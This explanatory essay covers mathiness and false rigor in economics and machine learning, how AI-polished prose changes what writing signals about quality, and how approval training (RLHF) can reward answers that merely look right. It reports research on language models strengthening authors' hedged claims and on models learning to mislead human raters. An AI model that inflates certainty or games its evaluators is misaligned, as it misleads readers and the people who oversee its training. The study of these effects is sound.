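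Names should influence readers more when they are in a hurry, because stopping early leaves them with more doubt. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos predict this for very difficult proofs and for readers short of time, but they didn't test it. The closest evidence is against the prediction. Javdani and Chang found that names had about the same effect on economists who completed the survey quickly as on those who took longer. However, the economists chose their own pace, and extra minutes may not help much with a statement that has no checkable answer. More time should help when it lets a reader finish checking a long proof. It probably helps less with judging whether a paper is important or its assumptions are reasonable, because an expert can read carefully to the end and still be unsure.

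## What is mathiness, and how does false rigor get past reviewers?

*Mathiness* is mathematics that makes an argument look rigorous without supporting its conclusions. The equations can all be correct. The problem usually arises when the author restates a result in words that claim more than the equations prove. Reviewers miss this because checking mathematics is slow, and because they can check a whole proof without asking whether it supports the sentence that follows it. Sometimes reviewers or colleagues notice the problem, but the paper is still published.

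Mathiness is harder to spot than Eriksson's nonsense equation, because the mathematics is on topic and its authors are often very good at it.

### Where the words and the symbols part

The economist Paul Romer (2015) introduced the term "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*. He defined it as mixing words and symbols, as real mathematical theory does, but leaving "ample room for slippage" between them and between claims about a model and claims about the world. His example of proper mathematical theory is Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory, in which "capital" refers both to a particular variable in the equations and to machines and buildings that economists can observe and measure.

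Romer's contrasting example is "location", an input that McGrattan and Prescott added to a model in 2010. Location has no unit of measurement, and nobody can observe it. They asserted without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an extra 5-year-old, and nothing in the equations helps answer that.

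His most detailed example is the model in Lucas and Moll's *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014). People in this model split their time between producing goods and looking for better ideas. Anyone who meets a more productive person while searching copies that person's productivity. If productivity had a maximum, growth would stop once everyone reached it. Lucas and Moll therefore assumed that good ideas never run out, which mathematically means that productivity has no upper limit even at the start.

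Taken literally, this assumption means somebody alive today already knows everything anyone will ever know. Lucas and Moll offered a more believable version, in which knowledge starts out limited and new ideas arrive from outside at some rate, which Romer calls β. They argued that the two versions are "observationally equivalent", however rarely new ideas arrive. If that were right, the odd assumption would be harmless, because nobody could use data to tell the versions apart.

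Romer's objection is about the order in which one takes two limits. For any fixed β above zero, growth eventually approaches the same rate as in the original version, about 2 percent a year. But for any fixed date, however distant, growth up to that date gets as close to zero as you like if β is small enough. A much simpler formula than the one in the model behaves the same way:

growth in year t = 2% × (1 − e^(−βt))

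If β is 0.05, growth in year 300 is practically 2 percent. If β is 0.0001, growth in year 300 is about 0.06 percent, and it takes nearly 7,000 years to reach 1 percent. Growth in both economies eventually approaches 2 percent, but anyone who measured it would immediately see the difference. Romer plotted growth rates for the actual model in the paper's *Appendix* and found the same pattern.

So the result about the limit is true, but "observationally equivalent" doesn't follow from it, since nobody can observe an economy after an infinite amount of time. Lucas and Moll did word the claim more narrowly in their introduction, applying it to "asymptotic behavior", meaning behavior in the very long run. That is fair warning to readers who know how much "asymptotic" limits the claim, but readers who remember only "observationally equivalent" will believe something false.

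In a later blog post, *Freshwater Feedback Part 1*, Romer pointed out a similar problem with the word "bounded". Lucas and Moll called the second version bounded because productivity has an upper limit at time zero. Their other assumptions remove that limit at every later moment, but they didn't say so in words.

Romer objected to drawing conclusions that a model doesn't support. He doesn't count ordinary mistakes as mathiness, and in *Mathiness and Academic Identity* he said he had nothing against abstract models or strange assumptions, including the assumption that ideas never run out.

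### What the critics disputed

Romer wrote that Lucas's sympathizers mostly accepted his facts in private. They told him that people at seminars had already pointed out how the limit on productivity disappears, and that anyone who dug into the mathematics could see it. In their view, the authors had therefore met their obligations and didn't need to volunteer anything that would weaken their case. They added that everybody does it. These critics are anonymous, and we have only Romer's account of what they said, but he also reproduced a public Twitter exchange in *Feynman Integrity*. In it, the economist Luis Garicano agreed that the authors should have laid out the issue transparently, but said that Lucas was less guilty of mathiness than 99 percent of his peers.

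David Glasner reports in *Romer v. Lucas* (2015) that when Romer asked Lucas about it, Lucas said he could have derived the result in a more roundabout way. Glasner thought the paper should have mentioned this, but called the offense no more than a misdemeanor. He also said he wasn't familiar with the mathematics in dispute.

Most of the argument was about motives. Romer accused a group of economists of "academic politics". He said they were committed to models with *price-taking*, in which firms accept the market price and can't set their own, and resorted to mathiness to defend these models against a rival approach. Romer had pioneered that rival approach, so he was not neutral. Scott Sumner complained in *Further thoughts on Paul Romer* that people need room to try out ideas without "nasty accusations about their motives". David Andolfatto, in a post titled *in after mathiness of discontent*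 (2015), wrote that he had assumed price-taking in his own work because it was convenient, and that Romer might just be frustrated that his theory hadn't replaced its rivals.

Andolfatto also defended Lucas's 2009 claim that adding knowledge embodied in books and machines to a growth model "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer called this false, because growth continues in any model where the variety of capital goods keeps increasing. Andolfatto read "by itself" as "not necessarily", which makes the claim true, and concluded that the dispute was about English. He may be right about what Lucas meant, but if two economists can't agree on whether a sentence contradicts well-known models, the sentence isn't closely tied to any mathematics, which was Romer's complaint.

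Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* excerpts an explanation of mathiness by the growth economist Dietrich Vollrath that doesn't depend on motives. Three assumptions are each attractive but can't all be true. The first is that doubling every physical input doubles output, because you could build a second identical factory. The second is that people sometimes earn money from ideas. The third is that each physical input earns exactly what it adds to production. If the first and third hold, paying for the physical inputs uses up all the revenue, leaving nothing to pay for ideas. In Vollrath's view, the economists Romer criticized were unwilling to give up the third assumption, so each of their papers had to drop one of the other two, and the mathiness lay in glossing over which one.

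Other economists questioned how unusual the named authors were. In *paul romer on mathiness* (2015), Noah Smith wrote that macroeconomic theory is full of mathiness, and that famous old economists merely get away with looser arguments. Joshua Gans, quoted in Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, replied that the claim that the problem is spreading needs testing, and that anecdotes don't settle it.

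None of these replies shows that the two versions of the Lucas–Moll model would look the same in data. Readers can accept Romer's mathematical point, which anyone with the training can check, without taking a view on why the authors wrote what they did.

### Models that change color

The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer described a related problem that can occur even when the words match the mathematics perfectly. His essay *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020), first circulated in 2014, discusses models whose assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it anyway.

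*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes his account of how this happens. It begins with a "bookshelf model", built to explore what would follow from assumptions that aren't absurd enough to dismiss out of hand. Other people then write "Q shows that X", when Q has shown only that X follows from those assumptions. Soon X sounds like a finding about the economy. If someone objects that the assumptions are unrealistic, defenders reply that all models are unrealistic and that this one is only meant to illustrate a mechanism. Once the objector has gone, the defenders go back to citing X in policy debates.

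One of Pfleiderer's examples was a 2012 working paper by DeAngelo and Stulz, "Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks". High leverage means funding a bank mostly with borrowed money, which was a contentious subject after the 2008 financial crisis. High leverage is optimal in the paper's model, but the model leaves out deposit insurance, taxes and conflicts of interest within the bank, which are among the main reasons people worry about leverage. DeAngelo and Stulz stated these exclusions openly, but the title makes a claim about banks without mentioning them.

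Pfleiderer doesn't object to unrealistic models. *カメレオン* (2014), a Japanese post on his essay, quotes his view that a theoretical model is only an argument that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions. A logically correct model may belong on the bookshelf, but before people use it to understand the economy, they should compare its assumptions with what they already know about the world. A reviewer can ask the authors to state in writing whether an assumption is a claim about the world or an illustration, and then treat the conclusion the same way.

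### Machine learning in 2018

Machine learning researchers had the same argument a few years later. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) described four bad habits that seemed to be getting more common in the field.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" criticizes papers that present speculation as explanation. One example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", which is roughly how the distribution of those signals changes as the network learns. They never specified how to measure this change, but later papers repeated the explanation as fact. When other researchers added noise to make the distributions unstable again, networks with batch normalization still trained well.

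Another habit was failing to identify where an improvement came from. A paper might propose a new network design along with several other changes, and credit the design for better results that came from more careful tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt cited work showing that an older kind of language model, once properly tuned, matched the newer designs that had supposedly surpassed it.

The third was mathiness, a term they took from Romer. They criticized the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training. The paper included a theorem that Adam converges on *convex* problems, which are shaped like a bowl and have no low point except the lowest. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem didn't cover Adam's main use. The proof also turned out to be wrong. Adam remained one of the most widely used training methods, which suggests that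 the theorem was never the reason to trust it. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticized one of Steinhardt's own earlier papers for including theory that had little bearing on the algorithm but might make the work look deeper.

The fourth was misusing language, for example by giving a simple component a name that suggests human thought, or by using an established technical term to mean something else. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, which summarized the critique for a wider audience, noted that authors use prose to cover gaps in their mathematics and mathematics to prop up weak prose. According to the bibliography of *pAI/MSc* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman took up the critique on his blog in 2019 and discussed the word "provably" and papers that read like advertisements.

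Lipton and Steinhardt reported the main objection to their argument, which came from some readers of their drafts, that a faster, messier field might make more progress than a careful one. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in neural networks for image recognition combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later proved unnecessary. Waiting for those tests would have delayed an important result. This is a decent reason to publish quickly, but it doesn't excuse claiming to know *why* something works. An author can report a result and say that its cause is still unknown without using any more computing time.

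NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, ran a reproducibility program in 2019 and now requires a checklist with each submission. On it, authors report whether they have stated all the assumptions behind each theoretical result and given complete proofs. Under the checklist's guidance, they should also discuss what happens if the assumptions fail. This addresses the problem directly, but it relies on authors to assess their own papers. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that one cause of the problem was a shortage of experienced reviewers in a fast-growing field, and that shortage has probably become worse. NeurIPS received about 4,900 submissions in 2018 and more than 21,000 in 2025.

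### An invented example

Suppose a paper proposes a new way to finish training a neural network. Training produces a long series of settings for the network's weights, w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_T, and researchers normally keep the last one. The paper proposes keeping the average of them all. It offers this theorem, where L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the network does on its training data:

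> **Theorem 1.** If L is convex, then the loss of the average weights is no higher than the average of the losses: L((w₁ + … + w_T)/T) ≤ (L(w₁) + … + L(w_T))/T.

The authors then train an image classifier both ways. Averaging raises accuracy on new images from 91 to 93 percent. They write, "Theorem 1 explains why averaging outperforms standard training."

The theorem is correct, and in fact it is a textbook result called Jensen's inequality. The experiment may be perfectly sound as well. But the sentence connecting them is wrong, and a reviewer could find this out by asking a few questions:

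- **Does the experiment satisfy the assumption?** No, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex. A one-line example shows how much this matters. If L(w) = (w² − 1)², the weights −1 and 1 both have a loss of 0, but their average, 0, has a loss of 1. Averaging two good solutions has produced a bad one.
- **Does the theorem make the same comparison as the experiment?** No. Standard training keeps the last weights, w_T, while the theorem compares the average weights with the average loss over the whole of training. Since early weights are usually terrible, beating that average is easy.
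- **Are they measuring the same thing?** No. The theorem is about loss on the training data, and the experiment measured accuracy on new images.
- **What would the authors have written if averaging had made things worse?** Probably that neural networks aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't apply. In that case the theorem can't explain the success either.

Only the first question needs mathematics, and to answer it the reviewer just has to know that neural networks aren't convex, which nearly everyone in the field knows. A reviewer who spends an hour checking the proof of Theorem 1 will find no errors. Deleting the last sentence, or replacing it with "Theorem 1 motivated the method, but we don't know why it works for neural networks", would fix the paper.

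The authors could also have tested the explanation by measuring how far the loss is from convex along the path between the weights. They could then have checked whether averaging helps most where the loss is closest to convex.

### Errors in published papers

Mathiness would be very hard to count, because someone would have to compare each claim in a paper with the mathematics behind it. Plain errors are easier to count, and they give some idea of how much checking reviewers do.

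In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on papers accepted by leading AI conferences and a journal. It looked for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas, derivations, calculations and tables. It found an average of 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 percent.

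Most of these mistakes were minor, and not all were mathematical. Papers may also have become longer, which would give the checker more text to find mistakes in. Still, the typical accepted paper apparently contains several errors that a careful reader could have demonstrated but that remained after peer review.

AI checkers may help less with mathiness than with errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Mathiness is often an omission too. Lucas and Moll, for example, left out a sentence saying that the limit on productivity disappears, but they wrote no false equation about it. Still, seven omissions is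 a small sample, psychology papers aren't mathematical economics, and Litvak didn't count false alarms.

### Do equations help a paper?

Many researchers believe that equations help a paper get through review. Lipton and Steinhardt report that an experienced colleague advised one of them, early in his PhD, to add more equations to a paper. The colleague didn't approve of this but thought reviewing worked that way. This is only an anecdote. Eriksson's experiment also supports the belief, but none of his participants were deciding whether to accept a paper. A proper test would send reviewers the same paper with and without an irrelevant theorem.

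Once a paper is published, equations seem to reduce how often it is cited, at least in biology. Fawcett and Higginson (2012) studied papers in ecology and evolution and found that each additional equation per page of main text was associated with 28 percent fewer citations. Papers without much theory of their own were especially unlikely to cite the equation-heavy ones. Equations in an appendix had no such effect. The study was observational, and equation-heavy papers may be cited less because they cover narrower subjects. But the appendix finding suggests that the equations themselves put some readers off.

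This is consistent with Eriksson's result, because people can admire a paper's quality without reading the mathematics, but they need to understand the mathematics at least roughly to build on the paper. So an equation could help an author with reviewers but leave the paper with fewer readers.

It also doesn't mean that biologists should drop equations. *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods*, a guide to statistical methods for comparing species, cites Fawcett and Higginson but points out that text usually can't replace equations. Its authors were more worried that papers scatter a method's assumptions and caveats across several sections, where users don't find them. *Theory, models and biology* adds that real biological systems are so complicated that modeling them often takes fairly sophisticated mathematics.

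### Why reviewers miss it

Checking a hard proof can take many hours, and a reviewer who skips it rarely suffers for it. Romer gives an example of how little checking can happen. A proof in Lucas's 2009 paper works only if α/γ is less than 1. The same page gives the equation

γ = αγ/(γ + δ)

where all three quantities are positive. Dividing both sides by γ and rearranging gives α = γ + δ, so α/γ must be *greater* than 1. This takes about a minute with a pencil. Romer didn't blame Lucas, since anyone who does mathematics makes slips like this. But colleagues had read the working paper, and reviewers and editors had handled the submission, and none of them caught it before publication. Romer concluded that they weren't paying attention to the mathematics. Lucas already had a Nobel Prize by then, and many of the mathematicians surveyed by Weber and colleagues admitted to trusting a proof they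 were refereeing because of who had written it.

Some reviewers couldn't check the mathematics even if they had the time. An applied machine learning paper with a theorem in it needs a reviewer who understands both the theory and the experiments, and few reviewers do. An editor might assign one reviewer for each, but then the theorist checks the theorem, the experimentalist checks the results, and nobody is responsible for checking the paper's claim about how the two are connected.

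Reviewers may also hesitate to say that they are confused. A reviewer who can't follow a derivation doesn't know whether it is badly explained or beyond them, and can't find out without working through it. Writing "I don't see why this follows" risks looking ignorant in front of an editor and the other reviewers. Saying nothing, or praising the "solid theoretical analysis", is safer. NeurIPS makes honesty easier by having reviewers rate their own confidence, and one of the middle ratings states that they didn't check the mathematics carefully. The people making the decision then know that the reviewer didn't check the proof carefully, but the proof still hasn't been checked. Computer-checked proofs solve that part of the problem, but software that verifies a theorem can't verify that the theorem explains an experiment.

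In the Lucas–Moll case, however, seminar audiences pointed out that the limit on productivity disappears, and Romer says that he and others told Lucas and Moll about the problem with the double limit before publication. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the claim anyway. Better checking won't help much if readers think of verbal summaries as advocacy and expect anyone interested to read the equations.

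Romer worries that mathiness will drive out real theory, as "lemons" drive good cars out of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from lemons won't pay full price for any car, so people with good ones stop selling. Likewise, readers whom mathiness has fooled too often will stop working through any paper with equations in it. Authors then have no reason to do the hard work of real theory, only mathiness is left, and mathematics loses all validity as a cue. The story is plausible, but Romer's evidence that economics was already in this state was a handful of papers.

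### The case for mathematics

Romer concluded that economists should use more mathematics. One of his criticisms of a 2008 paper by Boldrin and Levine was that it made false claims in words alone. He thought they would have caught the error if they had written down a formal argument tied closely to those words. Paul Samuelson, who did more than almost anyone to make economics mathematical, said in 1947 that expressing essentially mathematical ideas in prose took "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type". The long, discursive books that economists used to write often contradicted themselves, and the contradictions could be hard to prove.

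A similar argument applies to experimental science. The physicist Raymond Goldstein wrote *Are theoretical results 'Results'?* in response to referees who wanted a biology paper's results section to contain only inferences drawn directly from the data. He asked, "What language does the data speak?" and showed how a few lines of basic algebra and calculus could lead from a simple model of individual particles to a general law of diffusion, which the data then confirmed. His mathematics produced a prediction that could have failed, unlike Theorem 1 in the invented paper.

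The speed camera argument is another case where a little mathematics helps. Suppose a junction normally has r crashes a year, and luck adds u₁ in the first year and u₂ in the second, where either can be negative. Cameras go up between the two years and prevent c crashes. The count is then r + u₁ in the first year and r − c + u₂ in the second, so it falls by

c + u₁ − u₂

Regression to the mean comes from u₁, which was probably positive at most of the ten junctions the council picked. The consultant could write "a clear year-on-year reduction" without thinking about luck, but would have had to decide what to do with u₁ when writing the equation.

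## What does polish signal once AI can supply it?

Polish probably signals much less than it used to, and prose written largely by AI may even be a mild warning sign. Before language models, polished academic writing took time and skill, and authors who put both into their prose had often put them into the research too. It is also hard to explain a method clearly without understanding it, so writing forced authors to notice gaps in their thinking.

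Economists call a feature like polish a *costly signal*. It carries information because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it suggests. A team that knew exactly what it had done could write a clear methods section more easily than a team that had muddled through. The link between clear writing and careful work was always loose, since a careless team might include a gifted writer and a careful one might be writing in its third language. Now a language model can turn either team's notes into a tidy methods section in seconds.

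### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows what this does to a reader's judgment. The chance that a polished paper is sound is

P(sound | polished) = P(polished | sound) × P(sound) / P(polished)

where P(polished) is the share of all papers that are polished. The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose a pile contains 100 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, so a paper picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being sound. If 60 of the sound papers and 20 of the unsound ones are polished, then 60 of the 80 polished papers are sound, or 75 percent. The other rows of the table show what could happen once polish is cheap.

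| Sound papers with polish | Unsound papers with polish | Chance a polished paper is sound | Chance a rough paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |

In the second row, everyone uses AI to the same extent, so polish is no evidence of whether a paper is sound. In the third, researchers with weak papers use it a little more, perhaps because they hope good prose will make up for weak research. Polish then slightly lowers the chance that a paper is sound, and a rough paper is more likely to be sound than a polished one.

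A reader who learned to trust polish under the conditions in the first row will trust it too much in the others. The error grows if AI also increases the number of unsound papers. If there were 200 unsound papers instead of 100, and 90 percent of both sound and unsound papers were polished, a polished paper would have only a 33 percent chance of being sound, while the reader might still estimate 75 percent.

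### Two million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They collected about 2.1 million posted between January 2018 and June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv (fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (the social sciences, law and the humanities).

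The researchers had no record of which authors had used AI, so they estimated AI use from the abstracts. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. This let them estimate what share of a new abstract's sentences AI had modified. If the estimate was above 10 percent, they counted the paper as AI-assisted.

They then compared authors' output before and after their first AI-assisted paper, using authors who had no such papers as a comparison group. Adopting AI was associated with a rise in output of 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN. When they grouped authors by name and location, the estimates ranged from 23.7 to 89.3 percent. In a simpler model, the gain was 0.55 to 0.83 papers a year, for authors who had averaged about two.

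These figures probably overstate AI's effect. Authors count as adopters only if they post a paper, so the comparison group can include people who were giving up research. Authors may also turn to AI just when they have several projects to write up. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the month of adoption, but that removes only the most obvious part of this problem.

Their main finding about quality is that, among preprints with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, while among AI-assisted preprints, the more complex ones were less likely to have done so. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. The council employee's version of the speed camera argument scores about 80, and the consultant's much more complex version scores about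 20.

The same reversal appeared when the only measure was syllables per word, and again when it was promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. These scores matter because they don't depend on how quickly a paper found a publisher.

### Were reviewers fooled?

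The reversal is better evidence that polish is no longer a valid cue to quality than that it is misleading reviewers. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but if it had disguised them well, reviewers would have accepted those papers.

Publication is an imperfect measure of merit, so this isn't conclusive evidence of lost validity either. Reviewers may have rejected some research that was as good as what they accepted because they disliked its AI-sounding prose. To separate the effect of the prose from the quality of the research, experts would need to judge the research without seeing the original wording.

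The estimates of AI use could also be wrong. They agreed fairly well with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector (a correlation of 0.64), but much less well with those of a third method (0.15 to 0.30). Random mistakes would mix human and AI-assisted papers and make the two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the reversal.

A more serious problem is that "AI-assisted" covers both authors who had a model fix a few sentences and authors who had it write everything. If models write more complex prose than people do, the most complex papers in this group will tend to be the ones that AI mostly wrote. The reversal might then occur because authors who left the writing to AI did weaker research or checked their work less carefully, with complexity only a sign of how much AI wrote.

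Reviewers usually don't know whether an author used AI. When some submissions were written with AI and others without it, complex prose is a good sign in some papers and a bad sign in others, so on average they may learn very little from it.

### Submissions to one journal

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal they help edit, from January 2021 to early 2026. The sample included rejected papers, which researchers studying published work usually can't see. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Submissions rose by 42 percent after the release of ChatGPT, and AI-assisted writing accounted for nearly all of the growth.

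The table covers submissions after that release. Readability is the Flesch score in standard deviations from the average, so negative numbers mean prose that is harder to read than average. The last two columns give the share of submissions that editors rejected without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection) and the share that they invited authors to revise.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Readability | Desk rejection | Invitation to revise |
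|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The abstracts that relied most on AI were much harder to read. They had longer words, more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization", although they also used less passive voice and gave more specifics. These abstracts were more polished but less fluent, much like the consultant's version of the camera argument, so we can't assume that AI makes writing fluent.

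Difficult prose explains only a small part of the rejections. Papers with abstracts one standard deviation easier to read had a desk rejection rate two or three percentage points lower. After adjusting for readability and for where the authors worked, papers with fully AI-written abstracts still had a rate about 19 points higher than those with no AI in the abstract. Gartenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the papers were weaker in substance. They think editors mostly didn't recognize the text as AI-written, but they didn't test this, and editors who did recognize it may have read less charitably.

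Among submissions by the same author, the amount of AI use no longer made a significant difference to the decision. Heavy AI use may therefore mainly identify authors whose papers would have struggled anyway, which would still make it informative to an editor. Career incentives probably matter too, because AI-assisted submissions grew more at business schools that had increased their output in prestigious journals after a 2005 ranking started counting such papers.

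Readable prose was a slightly good sign at this journal, while complex human prose was a good sign among the preprints. So a reader can't assume that a style means the same thing everywhere, even before asking who wrote the text. AI prose can also change quickly. The preprint data end in mid-2024, and authors can ask newer models for short words and plain sentences, so complex prose may not identify AI writing for long.

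### Certainty that the author didn't express

The AI-heavy abstracts at *Organization Science* also contained fewer hedges. An author who asks a model to improve a paragraph may get back a stronger claim than they made. *From 'May' to 'Is'* tested how often this happens by having five language models rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings.

The models changed how certain the finding sounded in 38 to 64 percent of cases when asked only to paraphrase it, and in 44 to 75 percent when asked to rewrite it as if for *The New York Times*. Three of the five models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often. In one case, researchers had written that, to their knowledge, they were the first to show convincingly that a professional group was more accurate at matching faces. A model turned this into a "notable breakthrough"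 and credited the group with "unparalleled precision".

Another language model made these judgments, so the researchers checked it against 129 people, who compared 240 pairs of texts and said which sounded more certain. The model's answers matched the consensus better than the average person's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). But people agreed only weakly with one another, so there often isn't a clear right answer. In an earlier test on 100 pairs written to sound equally certain, the model still rated 13 pairs as different. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the general tendency to strengthen claims is harder to dismiss.

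Editing a whole abstract is closer to what authors do. When models paraphrased or summarized 500 abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. Nobody has yet checked the method for whole abstracts against human judgments in the same way.

Better models and better instructions help only somewhat. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of findings, compared with 75 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty cut the rate for paraphrases from 51 to 40 percent. These instructions also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which removes the overall bias toward confidence, but a model can still change an individual author's "may" to "is".

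People who knew the data used to choose a paper's hedges. If some authors now let software choose between "suggests" and "shows", readers can learn less about the evidence from that choice. Authors can prevent this by comparing the hedges before and after an AI rewrite, which takes a few minutes per abstract.

### Writing in a second language

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) lists "polished mediocrity" among the harms of handing research work to AI, and broader access among the benefits. That benefit could be large for researchers who write in a second language. Some reviewers mark down sound science for imperfect English, which AI editing can correct.

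In the preprint data, adopting AI was associated with 43.0 percent more papers on arXiv and 89.3 percent more on bioRxiv among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Among authors with white-sounding names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7 percent on arXiv to 46.2 percent on SSRN. Names and workplaces are a crude guide to first language, and writing more papers doesn't mean getting a fairer hearing. But one would expect this pattern if having to write in English had been holding people back.

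Fixing clumsy English could even have made polish more informative. Suppose editing had raised the share of sound papers with polish in the first row of the invented table from 60 to 80 percent, because careful researchers no longer looked careless, and left the share for unsound papers at 20 percent. A polished paper would then have had an 80 percent chance of being sound, up from 75 percent. This doesn't happen in practice because researchers with unsound papers can use the same tools.

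At *Organization Science*, teams working entirely at institutions outside the main English-speaking countries had a desk rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after adjusting for readability and AI use. Using more AI didn't measurably narrow the gap. Much of the gap may come from differences in topic, theory or methods, which better English can't fix.

These figures also provide little evidence about light editing. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline their own article and improve its phrasing, then revised it extensively by hand, and Pangram scored it at only 8.8 percent. If a researcher drafts a paper in imperfect English and has a model correct the grammar, the paper might also score close to zero. The journal's data are mostly a reason not to hand the writing over to AI. Submissions with scores between 15 and 30 percent did at least as well as those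 with lower scores.

### Going by the name instead

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge a manuscript by its writing will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. They didn't measure whether this is happening, but it is plausible, because a reader who loses one shortcut and has no more time to check the argument will probably rely more on the shortcuts that remain. *Organization Science* increased its number of deputy editors, who do the initial screening, from 6 to 11, and some of them still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

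The harm from relying on names would depend on which names readers use. The experiment with Vernon Smith's manuscript suggests that a famous author can make an enormous difference, while the much larger study of abstracts found that an author's university or country had little effect. Relying on fame would mostly hurt newcomers. Some of them are the same second-language writers whom AI editing helps, so their lack of fame could cancel that benefit.

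An author's record may also become a less reliable guide. Someone who earned a good reputation by writing two careful papers a year may now write three with AI. Readers who trust these papers because of the ones written before are assuming that the author still checks the work as carefully.

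## Does training on human approval teach AI to look right?

It does when raters can't tell an answer that looks right from one that is right. Approval training rewards a language model for whatever makes people approve of its answers. Being right is a good way to win approval when people can check the answer, but when they can't, an assured tone or an invented statistic may work just as well. The best-known experiment on this has serious problems, but other experiments suggest the same thing.

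### How approval training works

*Approval training* means training a language model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model that predicts their ratings, score highly. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a model that can already write and has three steps.

In the first step, the model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the one they think is better. Suppose the question is whether the speed cameras worked, and the answers are the council employee's paragraph and the consultant's. A rater in a hurry may well pick the consultant's. Developers collect thousands of choices like this.

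People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that a model writes during training. In the second step, developers therefore train a separate *reward model* to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The formula predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores. If raters pick the more polished of two equally sound answers 55 percent of the time, the best-fitting scores put the polished answer about 0.2 ahead. Nothing in the data indicates that this lead is undeserved.

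In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more common. The language model may be unable to answer a hard question correctly, but it can polish almost any answer. A feature that raters preferred 55 percent of the time can therefore end up in every answer. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces a cue such as polish in the same way it reinforces a correct answer.

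*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want (correctness), what human raters approve of, and what the reward model predicts raters will approve of. If a language model exploits a weakness that only the reward model has, its answers soon look bad to people, and developers can step in. If raters share the weakness, the answers keep looking better to the people who might otherwise have noticed the problem.

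### Picking the best of 16

An invented example shows how much a bias toward polish can lower the quality of the answer a developer selects. Suppose the developer has a model write 16 answers and keeps the one a rater scores highest. The score is the answer's true quality plus a bonus for polish. Quality and the bonus are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. A randomly chosen answer therefore has an expected quality of 0. If polish earns no bonus, the selected answer has an expected quality of about 1.77.

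If the bonus has a standard deviation of s, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), and on average quality makes up only 1/(1 + s²) of the winner's score. This gives

winner's expected score = 1.77 × √(1 + s²)

winner's expected quality = 1.77 / √(1 + s²)

| Standard deviation of polish bonus | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
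| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

Selection improves quality in every row, but the improvement shrinks as the bonus grows, while the scores make it look larger. Generating more answers is an inefficient way to make up for this. With the largest bonus, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an expected score of 7.25 but an expected quality of 1.45, which is lower than when an unbiased rater picks from 16.

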